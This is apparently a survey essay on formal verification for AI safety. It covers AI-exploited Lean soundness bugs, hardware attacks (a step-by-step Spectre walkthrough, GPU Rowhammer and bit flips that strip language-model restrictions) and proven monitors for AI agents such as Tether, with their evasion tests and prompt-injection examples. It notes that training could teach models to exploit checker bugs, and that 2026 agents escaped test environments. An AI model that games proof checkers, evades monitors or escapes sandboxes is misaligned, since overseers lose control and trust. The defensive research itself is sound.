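Soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false theorem, used to be rare in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody ever found one in the checker of Lean 3, the previous version. Rocq has had them periodically, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says the same of Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed several in a few months. The current checker is a different program with far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but AI clearly contributed. Patrick Hulin found one of the July bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such bugs, and Brossard quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

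An AI system trained to produce proofs that a checker accepts is rewarded even when a proof relies on a bug in the checker, so training could teach it to exploit such bugs without anybody intending this. A mathematician who stumbled on a proof of 0 = 1 would report it. The danger is greatest for proofs about software, because a false claim that a file parser is memory-safe doesn't attract immediate attention the way a false claim that the Collatz conjecture is wrong does.

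Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious, which in Lean's guidance include unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The receiver writes down the theorem, and the producer supplies a proof separately. According to Lean's description of the tool, comparator confirms that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the type check.

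Separating the two also stops hostile code from running in the same process as the checker and interfering with it, an attack that worked in Hulin's case. However, Kumar's bug got past comparator. According to Lean's notes on a later release, some of the bugs fixed in that release would also get past comparator unless the receiver also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Another option is to verify the checker. Kumar co-wrote a verified checker called Candle, which his company uses. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager on the LessWrong forum, points out that anyone who reviewed Kumar's Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. Its author bets that within a year, a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

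If a bug in the proof checker lets a false proof pass, users can recover with little effort. Once the developers have fixed the checker, anyone who kept the proof files can run them again, as Brossard advises for security-critical software. Valid proofs normally still pass, so only the false ones should fail.

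## What do the proofs assume about hardware?

A proof about software relies on a formal model of the processor that defines what each instruction does. In Appel's model, for example, a load instruction changes one register and nothing else. Developers can fix a bug in the proof checker and run the proofs again, but that doesn't help if the chip behaves differently from the model.

On a real chip, a load also leaves a copy of the data in a cache, a small and fast memory, so the next load from that address takes less time. Loads repeated fast enough can change bits stored nearby. Other processors in the same machine run their own software and may write to the same memory. Attackers have exploited all of these effects, and a valid proof about the main processor's instructions doesn't prevent such attacks.

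seL4's developers assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. Their model leaves out caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recently used address translations. If a kernel withdraws a program's access to some memory but an old translation stays in the TLB, the program may still be able to use that memory. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a formal model of the TLB among its current work.

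### Where the processor models come from

*Ecosystem for Trustworthy IT* (Lüth, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) surveys ten years of research on verification where hardware meets software. It lists formal models of most instruction sets that matter in industry, including x86, Armv8 and RISC-V. One x86 model exposed errors in the manual. x86 is so complex that some researchers have tried to work out its rules by running programs and observing the results.

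RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard, has adopted a model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Tools can turn a Sail description into an emulator or into definitions for the proof assistants Isabelle, Rocq and HOL4. Teams that use different ones can therefore start from the same description of the processor. However, Lüth and colleagues suspect the generated definitions are awkward to work with.

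Somebody must also show that the chip matches the model. Manufacturers have good reason to try, since a division bug in Intel's Pentium cost the company $475 million. Intel and Arm both use formal verification when designing chips. But as Lüth and colleagues point out, a company's internal proof doesn't help its customers, who also need the formal model it was based on. For x86, that model isn't always available.

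Even a chip that follows its instruction set perfectly can leak secrets, because the instruction set doesn't specify how long each instruction takes. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) reports tests of three commercial processor cores for cache-timing weaknesses. Of the weaknesses tested, 65.9% were present in all three cores, 6.8% were in none, and the remaining 27% or so were in some cores but not others. A programmer who knows only that a chip is RISC-V can't tell which of the weaknesses in that last group it has.

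### How Spectre leaks a secret

The array-reading code in the packet-filter example tests that a position is inside the array before reading it. Processors often guess the result of such a test and carry on, undoing the work if the guess was wrong. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, exploits this:

1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid positions, so the processor comes to expect the test to succeed.
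2. The attacker then gives a position outside the array. Before the test finishes, the processor reads a secret byte from there.
3. The next instructions use that byte to choose which entry of a second table to read. The entry goes into the cache.
4. The test fails, and the processor restores its registers. As *SoK* (2021) explains, the cache keeps its changes.
5. The attacker measures how long each table entry takes to read. The fast one reveals the byte.

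An attacker can read a program's secret even when the program never outputs it and every instruction has the effect that the instruction set specifies. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes an attack of this kind that read the entire memory of a test program, and shows that JavaScript code could use it to get around a browser's sandbox.

This didn't contradict seL4's confidentiality theorem, because the observer in the theorem sees only stored data, not how long a load takes. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the verification doesn't model time and so can't support any claim about timing. The proofs of functional correctness and integrity don't assume that such leaks are absent, although an attacker could log in with a password stolen this way.

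In *Crisis*, written soon after Spectre was disclosed, the Trustworthy Systems team confirmed that one program running on seL4 could use Spectre against another, and that the kernel itself was vulnerable. Meltdown, a related processor flaw, also affected seL4, and the team expected the fix to slow seL4 more than it slowed conventional kernels. The developers had avoided function pointers to make verification easier, which may also have protected the kernel from a variant of Spectre that exploits them. The team was investigating whether it had.

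### Time protection

Operating systems already stop programs from reading each other's memory. Qian Ge and her colleagues argued in *Time Protection* (2018) that they should also stop programs from affecting each other's speed, and built a version of seL4 that tries to do so. It separates programs into domains and protects shared hardware in two ways:

- **Partitioning:** Large caches choose where to keep data by its physical address. The kernel gives each domain addresses that map to different parts of the cache, so one domain can't displace another's data.
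- **Flushing and padding:** Small caches and branch predictors inside the core can't be divided in this way. The kernel clears them when it switches domains, then waits until a fixed time before starting the next one. Without the wait, the time needed for clearing would itself leak information, because it depends on how much data the previous domain had changed.

The chip has to support this. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested could not flush many of these components or, in some cases, switch them off, so some channels could not be closed. Researchers at ETH Zürich have since added an instruction, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V core. It clears everything inside the core that could carry such a leak, and waits for a set time. The extra circuitry takes up about 0.4% of the core.

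Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, set out to prove that the method works. They couldn't reason about the exact order of memory accesses, because chipmakers leave it unspecified. Instead, they kept a set TA of all the addresses that the kernel might touch while a domain runs, and proved, in simplified form:

```
if    stored data stays confidential between domains,
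and   TA always lies inside the running domain's partition,
and   every domain switch flushes and pads correctly,
then  data stays confidential even from an observer
      who can measure time
```

The set can be larger than necessary without harm, as long as it stays inside the partition. The theorem assumes that the hardware meets explicit requirements, for example that the time taken to flush the core depends only on what is inside the core.

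Buckley and colleagues also found a flaw in the original design. Ge's kernel loaded some shared data into the cache at each switch so that the cache would always be in the same state, but this is guaranteed to work only if one knows the cache's exact rule for discarding data. They now believe that a different design can avoid the problem. They also measured a leak through the kernel's own code, from which an attacker could learn roughly 0.01 bits per observation when two domains shared one copy of the kernel. With separate copies, the measured leak fell to the level of sampling error.

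The proof of the complete kernel isn't finished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), a set of slides presented in September, shows that the original plan had left more than 685 breakages in existing proofs after earlier repairs. The seL4 Summit (2026) programme describes a "crucial rethink" of the approach and calls the verification ongoing. The 2023 theorem also covers only a single core, and only domains that don't communicate.

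An AI server has many cores, and its programs communicate constantly, so operators can't rely on time protection yet. They can instead avoid sharing hardware, for instance by running an agent's commands on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. The commands then can't learn about the weights through shared caches, although the two machines may still communicate over a network.

*Granite* (2026) presents a method that chip designers can use to prove that a processor design leaks no more through timing than a written contract permits. Programmers would then know which operations to avoid using on secret data. The proof covers the processor's design, so the manufacturer would have to produce the proof or publish enough of the design for someone else to do it.

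### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and bits there change. The program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, so a proof that it stays within its permissions doesn't prevent the damage.

Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to carry one out on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI models run. In *GPUHammer* (2025), they tested three NVIDIA cards and found eight flipped bits on an RTX A6000 with error correction switched off, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

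One flipped bit was enough to ruin an image-recognition model. The researchers tried four of the eight flips on five such models, which stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number with a five-bit exponent. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit from 0 to 1, which adds 16 to the exponent and so multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Either flip cut the average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, and the best model fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two flips had almost no effect.

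These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were usually enough. The attacker also had to share the card with the victim. NVIDIA's features for dividing a card's memory between customers, or giving a whole card to one customer, would have blocked this particular attack.

Lin and colleagues recommended switching on error-correcting memory, which slowed AI workloads on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. This memory stores extra check bits with each block of data, and the usual kind corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. Three flips can look like a single flip in different data, so the memory may "correct" the block to the wrong value without reporting an error.

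A year later, this defence failed on the same type of card. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA card with error correction off. They then turned error correction on for the A6000, the only one of the four where they could. Roughly once an hour, the attack caused an error that the card could detect but not correct, which made the card unusable until someone reset it. They also found one undetected three-bit error that let an ordinary user take full control of the host computer.

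That attack worked even with an IOMMU limiting the card's access to the host's memory, so an IOMMU may not be enough to protect the host from a GPU with an unverified driver. The result comes from one card, and finding usable bit flips took about four days. The researchers saw no flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in most large AI servers. This doesn't show that HBM is immune, since different access patterns might work and built-in error correction can hide single flips.

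A proof that an inference server loads exactly the released weights doesn't stop those weights from changing later. Operators can periodically recompute a checksum of the weights, which would catch lasting changes. An attacker might want to alter a model's behaviour subtly rather than break it. Lin and colleagues cite PrisonBreak (2025), in which Coalson and colleagues removed language models' restrictions with at most 25 chosen bit flips. The eight flips in GPUHammer would be unlikely to hit the right bits, but GPUThor reports many more, which makes such an attack more plausible.

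### Processors that calculate wrongly

Some processors give wrong answers without any attack. In 2021, Google engineers reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced missing files to a core that sometimes computed the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0 instead of 156. Such errors made a decompression program treat some files as empty. A verified decompression program could have lost the same files.

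The problem also affects AI training. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six to silent data corruption. Those are only the cases Meta noticed. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because the result is already wrong when it reaches memory.

Operators can regularly test their processors or repeat important calculations on different ones. Some results take much less work to check than to compute. For example, if a GPU returns C as the product of matrices A and B, the host can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. With exact arithmetic, each test detects a wrong C at least half the time, so the chance that 20 tests all miss it is less than one in a million. AI systems use rounded arithmetic, so the host must allow small differences, and small errors may go undetected.

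### The processors that the model leaves out

Besides the main processor, many servers have a management processor that lets administrators restart the machine or install software remotely. Disks, network cards and GPUs also run their own firmware. A flaw in any of these can defeat a verified kernel if the device can write to the kernel's memory or replace the kernel before it starts. Caliptra, the component meant to check firmware before it runs, had a flaw that let unchecked firmware through.

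Lüth and colleagues illustrate the complexity of hardware with an old mobile chip, the Texas Instruments OMAP 4460. Besides its two main cores, it has smaller control processors, a signal processor and a graphics unit. The chip can translate addresses in so many ways that a bad configuration could create a loop. Researchers have modelled such memory systems in Isabelle and can prove that a given configuration has no loops. A proof that includes only the main cores' instruction set would not cover the other processors or the address translation.

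Public formal models cover only parts of how GPUs behave. NVIDIA documents PTX, an intermediate language, and in 2019 its researchers published a formal model of how PTX programs share memory. But the driver translates PTX into the chip's instructions, and NVIDIA has published no complete definition of those. AMD publishes manuals for its GPU instruction sets, which would be a better starting point for a formal model. None of the instruction-set models that Lüth and colleagues list is for a GPU.

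The Rowhammer researchers had to discover much of the hardware's behaviour by experiment, because NVIDIA doesn't reveal how addresses map to rows of memory and even privileged software can't see the physical addresses. Anyone writing a formal model of these cards would face the same obstacle. NVIDIA has opened the source code of its Linux kernel driver, but much of the work happens in closed firmware on the GPU. Engineers can prove that an inference program computes the right formula according to PTX or a similar definition, but they need the manufacturer's help to extend that proof to the chip.

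### What the remedies assume

Each remedy reduces what people have to trust about the hardware, but leaves assumptions of its own.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal instruction-set model | Mistakes about what instructions do | The chip matches the model |
| Time protection | Leaks through caches and predictors | The chip can partition, flush and wait as required |
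| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits in stored data | The data was correct when stored, and few bits flip together |
| CHERI | Software using memory outside its permissions | The circuit enforces the rules correctly |
| Verified processor | Errors in the processor's design | The tools and factory reproduce the design |
| Attestation | Someone secretly loading different software | The signing key is secret, and the firmware that checks the software is sound |

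CHERI is an extension to instruction sets that replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the range of memory it covers and what a program may do there. The hardware marks genuine capabilities with a tag that software can't forge. If a program has a capability for a 64-byte array and tries to read byte 64, one past the end, the processor blocks the read. The program may crash, but an attacker can't use the mistake to read other data. CHERI is useful for large programs that nobody is likely to verify, such as an agent's web browser.

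Arm built Morello, a prototype processor with CHERI. In 2022, Thomas Bauereiss and his colleagues proved in Isabelle that no sequence of Morello instructions can give code more access than the capabilities it can already reach allow, at least until it hands control to another part of the system. Their proof covered Arm's official 62,000-line specification, so proofs about full industrial instruction sets are feasible. But it doesn't show that Morello's circuits follow the specification or that they don't leak information through timing. Lüth and colleagues list another project that checked a RISC-V processor design, with a focus on its CHERI extensions.

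The proofs for the light-bulb and CakeML processors extend further, to a description of the circuit, but those processors are far too slow to run a large AI model.

With attestation, a chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, using a key stored inside the chip. A developer can then send model weights only to servers that are running the verified version of the inference software. As with signed code, the signature doesn't show that the software is safe. An attacker who has the key can fake the signature. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers in an attack called TEE.fail, by recording signals between the processor and memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a data centre's own staff may have.

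The assumption that the factory built the chip as designed is the hardest to check. Researchers showed in 2013 that someone in a chip factory could weaken a random-number generator by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors without changing the visible layout, so a buyer who compared the chip with its verified design under a microscope might find no difference.

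## How can proofs limit an AI agent whose model is unverified?

Nobody can write down what a good answer from a model is, so a proof about an agent has to concern the software around the model. In most proposals from 2026, the model may request any action, and a small component decides whether the action goes ahead. The proofs cover only that component.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, state the assumption in its purest form. They treat the model as an oracle that may output any action at all, and require the layer around it to enforce the policy for every output. In outline, the theorem is:

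```
for every sequence of actions that the model could request,
  the actions that the layer lets through obey the policy
```

As with the sandbox proofs described earlier, the model's reasons for a request don't matter. The theorem can only cover policies about actions that pass through the layer.

### What a monitor can enforce

Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. It sees every security-relevant action before it happens and can refuse it. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, set three requirements:

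- The programs under control can't tamper with the monitor.
- No action gets around the monitor.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

*Securing AI agents*, a blog essay, divides the verification work similarly. Engineers must prove that every action with side effects reaches the monitor and that each of the monitor's verdicts matches the policy. The two proofs can be done separately, and neither involves the model.

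In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a single run of a program and can only stop it. He concluded that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy judges each run on its own and is a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment. Otherwise, the monitor never reaches a point where it can determine that stopping the run is right. The monitor must also be able to detect the bad step before it happens and prevent it.

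A monitor can enforce the rule "never write outside this folder". If an agent writes to /etc/passwd, nothing it does afterwards can make that run acceptable. The monitor receives the path before the write happens, so it can block the write.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "never mislead the user". If the agent reports that a backup has finished, whether this misleads the user depends on facts the monitor may not see and on what the user takes "finished" to mean. The agent could therefore take identical actions in two runs and mislead the user in only one of them, but the monitor has to treat both runs the same. An agent can also mislead by leaving something out, and there may be no definite moment when the omission becomes final. Engineers can enforce a narrower rule, for example that the agent may report a finished backup only after the backup program has returned a success code, but an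 agent that obeys this rule could still mislead the user about everything else.

A monitor also cannot enforce confidentiality in its strict form, because that requires comparing several runs. It can instead label sensitive data and track the labels, which requires only one run but is more restrictive than necessary.

### One upload, from request to verdict

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind for agents that run shell commands. In its main example, data/servers.csv holds a company's inventory. The agent may read this file and may upload status reports to api.github.com, but the inventory must not leave the machine. The agent uploads scratch/report.txt, copies the inventory over that report, and then runs the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and refuse the second.

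Tether gives each file a confidentiality label, which is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret in ascending order. It also keeps a "taint", the highest label of any data that has reached the model. The inventory starts as Sensitive, and the report and the taint start as Public. A simplified rule for uploads is:

```
on upload(file, host):
  allow if max(taint, label(file)) is Public, otherwise deny
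```

The second upload then goes as follows:

1. The agent requests the command.
2. Tether runs it on a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A local proxy holds any network traffic.
3. The record shows that the program read scratch/report.txt and connected to api.github.com. Tether translates this into upload(scratch/report.txt, api.github.com).
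4. The monitor looks up the labels. The copy made the report Sensitive. The taint is still Public, because copying a file doesn't show its contents to the model.
5. The maximum is Sensitive, so the monitor refuses. The proxy drops the request, and Tether discards the layer and leaves the labels unchanged.

If the monitor allows a command, Tether keeps the file changes it has just examined instead of running the command again. This avoids the gap between check and use that let a symbolic link defeat the file monitor described earlier. Network traffic is harder to undo. The proxy forwards a request once the policy has allowed everything up to that point, so a script could send a permitted message and then attempt a forbidden write. Tether would discard the script's file changes, but the message would already have been sent.

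The same rule works however many temporary files the agent uses, because each copy passes on the label. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an Amazon monitor that searches a log of past events and keeps no labels. A precise Dogwood policy needs a separate pattern for each chain of copies. With five ways of copying and chains of up to four copies, that makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 patterns, and a chain of five copies matches none of them.

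Labels can also block harmless actions. If the agent prints the inventory on its screen, the taint rises to Sensitive, and none of Tether's 11 kinds of action lowers it. Under the rule above, the agent then can't upload anything, even a public file. Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add actions that lower labels, but somebody would then have to decide when the agent may use them.

### A proof that covers runs of any length

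Tether's policy language is embedded in Lean, so the proofs concern the same definitions that the monitor runs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that Secret data never reaches the model if the taint starts no higher than Sensitive. The main part of the argument is short:

- Only reading a file and receiving network data can raise the taint. The new taint is the maximum of the old taint and the label of the source.
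- The policy refuses both actions if the source is Secret. If it allows one, the old taint and the source's label are both at most Sensitive, and so is their maximum.
- Other allowed actions leave the taint alone, and refused actions change nothing.

The taint is therefore at most Sensitive after any number of actions. The full guarantee also needs a proof that labels follow the data through every copy. Sistla and colleagues used an AI model to look for proofs like these and Lean to check them.

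Tether was tested by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. It was compared with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an AI model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

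With the policy in its instructions, Auto Mode raised fewer false alarms than Tether but missed about one attack in nine. Neither configuration of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on new tasks. Even at a rate of 4.7%, if one run in a thousand were an attack, operators would see about 47 false alarms for each real one. Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files whether or not the agent needs them.

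The agents in the recordings weren't trying to evade Tether. In a separate experiment, Sistla and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around it in ten tasks. Gemini's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the team fixed bugs that these attacks and other tests exposed. Ten tasks are too few to show that no bugs remain.

### Actions that arrive with a proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the proof-carrying idea to single actions. Two parties sign a formal contract, and a program called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools. Each tool call must include a proof that the contract will still hold, whatever the tool returns. The Airlock computes the statement that must be proved, as the kernel did for packet filters.

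Their example is a travel agency's agent that books a trip for a family with a budget of €2,000. Each booking names a maximum charge, including fees. Suppose the agent has already committed €900 and wants to book a second hotel for up to €1,200. It would have to prove:

```
for every charge c from 0 to 1200:  900 + c <= 2000
```

This is false for any charge above €1,100, so there is no proof and the Airlock refuses the call. The agent can try again with a maximum of €1,100. The contract names the consulate as the only permitted recipient of the family's passport, so if a planted email tells the agent to send it to a stranger, that call fails too, even if the Airlock doesn't recognise the email as an attack.

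Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment for every possible agent, under assumptions that aren't about the agent. They argue that an ordinary policy engine can enforce only rules simple enough to decide immediately, whereas a contract can contain any precise statement. Their travel example doesn't need this freedom, because a few comparisons would be enough to check each clause. That freedom would matter more for an agent whose unusual plan is safe for reasons no policy author anticipated.

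Some clauses in the contract need judgement. For example, the family wants hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, so both sides choose an AI model and a prompt in advance, and the contract treats that model's rating as the truth. The Airlock records the rating so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. But the rating model reads reviews written by strangers, and hostile text in a review might make it give a wrong rating, in which case the proof would still be valid.

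Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, use the word "proof" for something weaker. Their system turns an action and the safety rules into formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true. Suppose that an agent may transfer at most 5,000 a day, has already sent 4,500 in small amounts and now requests another 900. The solver looks for a violation:

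```
new_total = 4500 + 900   and   new_total > 5000
```

The solver finds a value that satisfies both formulas, a new total of 5,400, so the system refuses the action. If the agent had requested 300, no value would satisfy both formulas, and the action could go ahead. That result shows only that one action is consistent with the rules, whereas Tether's theorems show that following the rules prevents certain kinds of harm over a whole run. The receiver also has to trust the solver, which is far more complex than a small proof checker.

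Wu and colleagues report no successful attacks and no false alarms in repeated trials of a money-transfer task. Their system also withstood a 12-round attempt to extract data from a simulated company. The central calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average, excluding everything else that happens before an action runs. Two scenarios are weak support for a title that begins "Provably Secure", although the paper makes the guarantee conditional on stated assumptions.

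### Programs passed between agents

A proof about a program needs checking only once, whereas a monitor has to check every action. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala imagines AI agents that sell each other new skills as code with proofs attached. He gives event-stream as an example of what a signature can't catch. The new maintainer of this popular JavaScript package slipped in a vulnerability that appeared only in circumstances related to bitcoin.

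Chlipala prefers proofs to sandboxes, partly because verified code can run without monitoring. The other reasons are that a sandbox often can only halt a program that misbehaves, can't show that the program computes the right answer, and typically can't stop leaks through side channels. The code's buyer still has to choose what the seller must prove, which Chlipala considers hard.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that does something similar for tools an agent writes for itself. The agent writes each tool in Lean, and the tool's type lists the permissions it needs. The system admits the tool only if the agent already holds those permissions. Part of this guarantee is a theorem, but the build process, not a proof, prevents programs from forging permissions.

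### Checking the permissions before the agent starts

OpenShell, an open-source product from NVIDIA, runs agents in sandboxes. The operator writes a policy in YAML, a plain-text configuration format, to set which files and network services the agent may use. According to NVIDIA, the sandbox can let an agent read data through a service but not write data through it.

Permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. OpenShell therefore includes a policy prover, which uses the solver Z3 to check whether the permissions stay within boundaries set by the operator. The version that the developer zredlined (2026) submitted in April checked whether data could leave the sandbox and whether the agent could write despite a policy meant to be read-only. It found both problems in a test policy.

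In the inventory example, an agent that may read data/ and post to api.github.com could send the inventory out. A solver can detect this before the agent starts. But the OpenShell policy that Sistla and colleagues wrote for the example allowed both uploads, because it does not connect the contents of an upload to the inventory. The operator has to block both or accept the risk.

| System | Language for the rules | What it establishes | What people must trust | Cost |
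|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | A small language inside Lean | The policy's guarantees hold over every sequence of modelled actions | Linux, tracing tool, proxy, translation into actions, Lean | Tracing slows every command, by an amount the paper doesn't give |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Formal logic, with proofs in Lean | The contract's clauses hold at every moment | Proof checker, Airlock, descriptions of the tools, appointed rating models | The agent must find a proof for each call |
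| Provably Secure Agent Guardrail | First-order logic | One action is consistent with the rules | Solver, translation into formulas, rules | 0.44 ms for the central calculation |
| OpenShell's prover | YAML permissions | The modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundaries | Solver, model of the permissions, sandbox | None while the agent runs |

Tether's policy engine is small, but the complete monitor also includes Linux, which makes it far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement. Sistla and colleagues exclude kernel exploits and sandbox escapes from their guarantee.

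### Keeping hostile text out of the plan

These systems limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), tries to prevent hostile text from choosing the actions in the first place. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return values to that program.

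Suppose a user asks the agent to send some notes to the address in Bob's last email. A sentence planted in the email could make the second model return the wrong address, but it couldn't add a step that deletes files. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so a policy can block private notes from being sent to an address taken from an untrusted message.

The protection comes from this division of labour, not from a machine-checked proof of the software, and it reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Sistla and colleagues say that designs of this type assume developers know in advance what each tool does, but a shell command can do almost anything.

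### Certificates for agents that nobody can inspect

A company that hires another firm's agent may not be allowed to see its model, its data or its reasoning. Gabbay proposes that such an agent attach a short cryptographic certificate to each important action. The first step turns the policy into arithmetic, where zero means "true" and any positive number means "false". An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if they all are. "Or" becomes multiplication.

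Suppose that a payment must go to account 17 or account 23, and that the total must equal the amount plus the fee. The policy becomes:

```
(account - 17)² × (account - 23)²  +  (total - amount - fee)²  =  0
```

A payment of 900 to account 17 with a fee of 20 and a total of 920 gives zero. The same payment to account 19 gives 4 × 16 = 64, so it breaks the policy. Existing cryptographic methods can convince a receiver that such an expression is zero without revealing the account or the amounts.

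The receiver doesn't have to trust the agent or repeat its calculation. But the certificate is about numbers, so something else must ensure that the bank makes the payment they describe. Gabbay outlines the method and leaves questions about specification, auditing and deployment to a full implementation.

The Airlock instead uses a contract to bind an agent that the client can't inspect. Both parties use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running, so attacks like TEE.fail threaten this design too.

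### Does the description match the action?

Every monitor in this section checks a description of an action. Tether's theorems are about upload(file, host), but the computer runs a shell command, which unverified code translates into that form. If the translation omits a file that the command read, the monitor may approve an upload that leaks the file, even though the approval is correct for the description it received.

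Tether's translation is conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data went from the first to the second. This is safe because naming too many sources can only raise a label. Other mistakes would be dangerous whether Tether reported too much or too little. For example, deleting a file resets its label to the lowest level, so reporting a deletion that never happened would make a sensitive file look public.

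Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random plans for copying and merging files. They worked out which labels each plan should produce, carried it out using randomly chosen commands and system calls, and compared the expected labels with the actual ones. The tests showed that an early version missed hard links, which could also get past the repaired file monitor. Some Linux features move data without the usual system calls, and Tether blocks the known ones.

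The same weakness appears even where the monitor's own code carries a proof. In L3M, a theorem shows that an agent's file tools can't name a path that climbs out of its folders. But the theorem covers only the path's text, so a separate check at run time has to catch symbolic links, as Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge.

In the travel contract, the description of the booking tool includes the assumption that no hotel will charge more than the stated maximum. If a hotel charges more, the Airlock's records will show a trip within budget even though the family paid more than its budget. Ciliberto and colleagues make someone responsible for each such assumption, which may help the family get its money back.

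Even a perfectly accurate description leaves out what the data means. For example, an agent that plants a back door in a program it is allowed to edit has made a permitted write to a permitted file. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena as requiring a person or an AI model to judge the content. They suggest adding a trusted AI classifier for such cases, but acknowledge that the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

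## How much does a system gain when only some of its parts are verified?

Sistla and colleagues proved guarantees about Tether's policy, but Tether runs on Linux, which nobody has verified. Most systems that contain verified software also contain unverified software. Whether the verified parts help depends largely on what an attacker can reach without going through them. The best example of a mixed system that worked is a helicopter that hackers failed to take over. The AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 did so through unverified software, and their routes show what a proof would have had to cover.

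### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to protect vehicles from hackers. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, describes the work on a research quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA attacked the original helicopter and gained enough control that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

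Each aircraft has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The engineers rebuilt the mission computer, although Brookings, a US think tank, says in a popular account that the new software went into the flight computer.

On the quadcopter, the designers assumed that the camera, its drivers and all outside communication might be hostile. They arranged the mission computer roughly like this:

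```
ground station <-> radio link <-> crypto component <-> flight computer

^

|

v
                       Linux: camera, WiFi, payload software
```

Linux runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Linux can exchange messages with the crypto component but can't read that component's memory, so it can't steal the encryption keys. Only the crypto component can reach the driver for the flight computer's connection, and it forwards only authenticated commands. The system's security therefore depends on seL4 keeping the programs apart and on the small crypto component working correctly.

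The Little Bird already had a large Linux application, so Boeing's engineers changed it in stages. They first moved the whole application into a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into several virtual machines with narrow connections between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4 and left the camera and WiFi on Linux. Some parts of the resulting mission computer therefore had much stronger assurance than others.

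| Part | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proofs of functional correctness and security |
| Kernel's access rights | A tool generated them, with a proof that they match the design |
| Program that sets up those rights at start-up | Proof about a precise model of the program, not its code |
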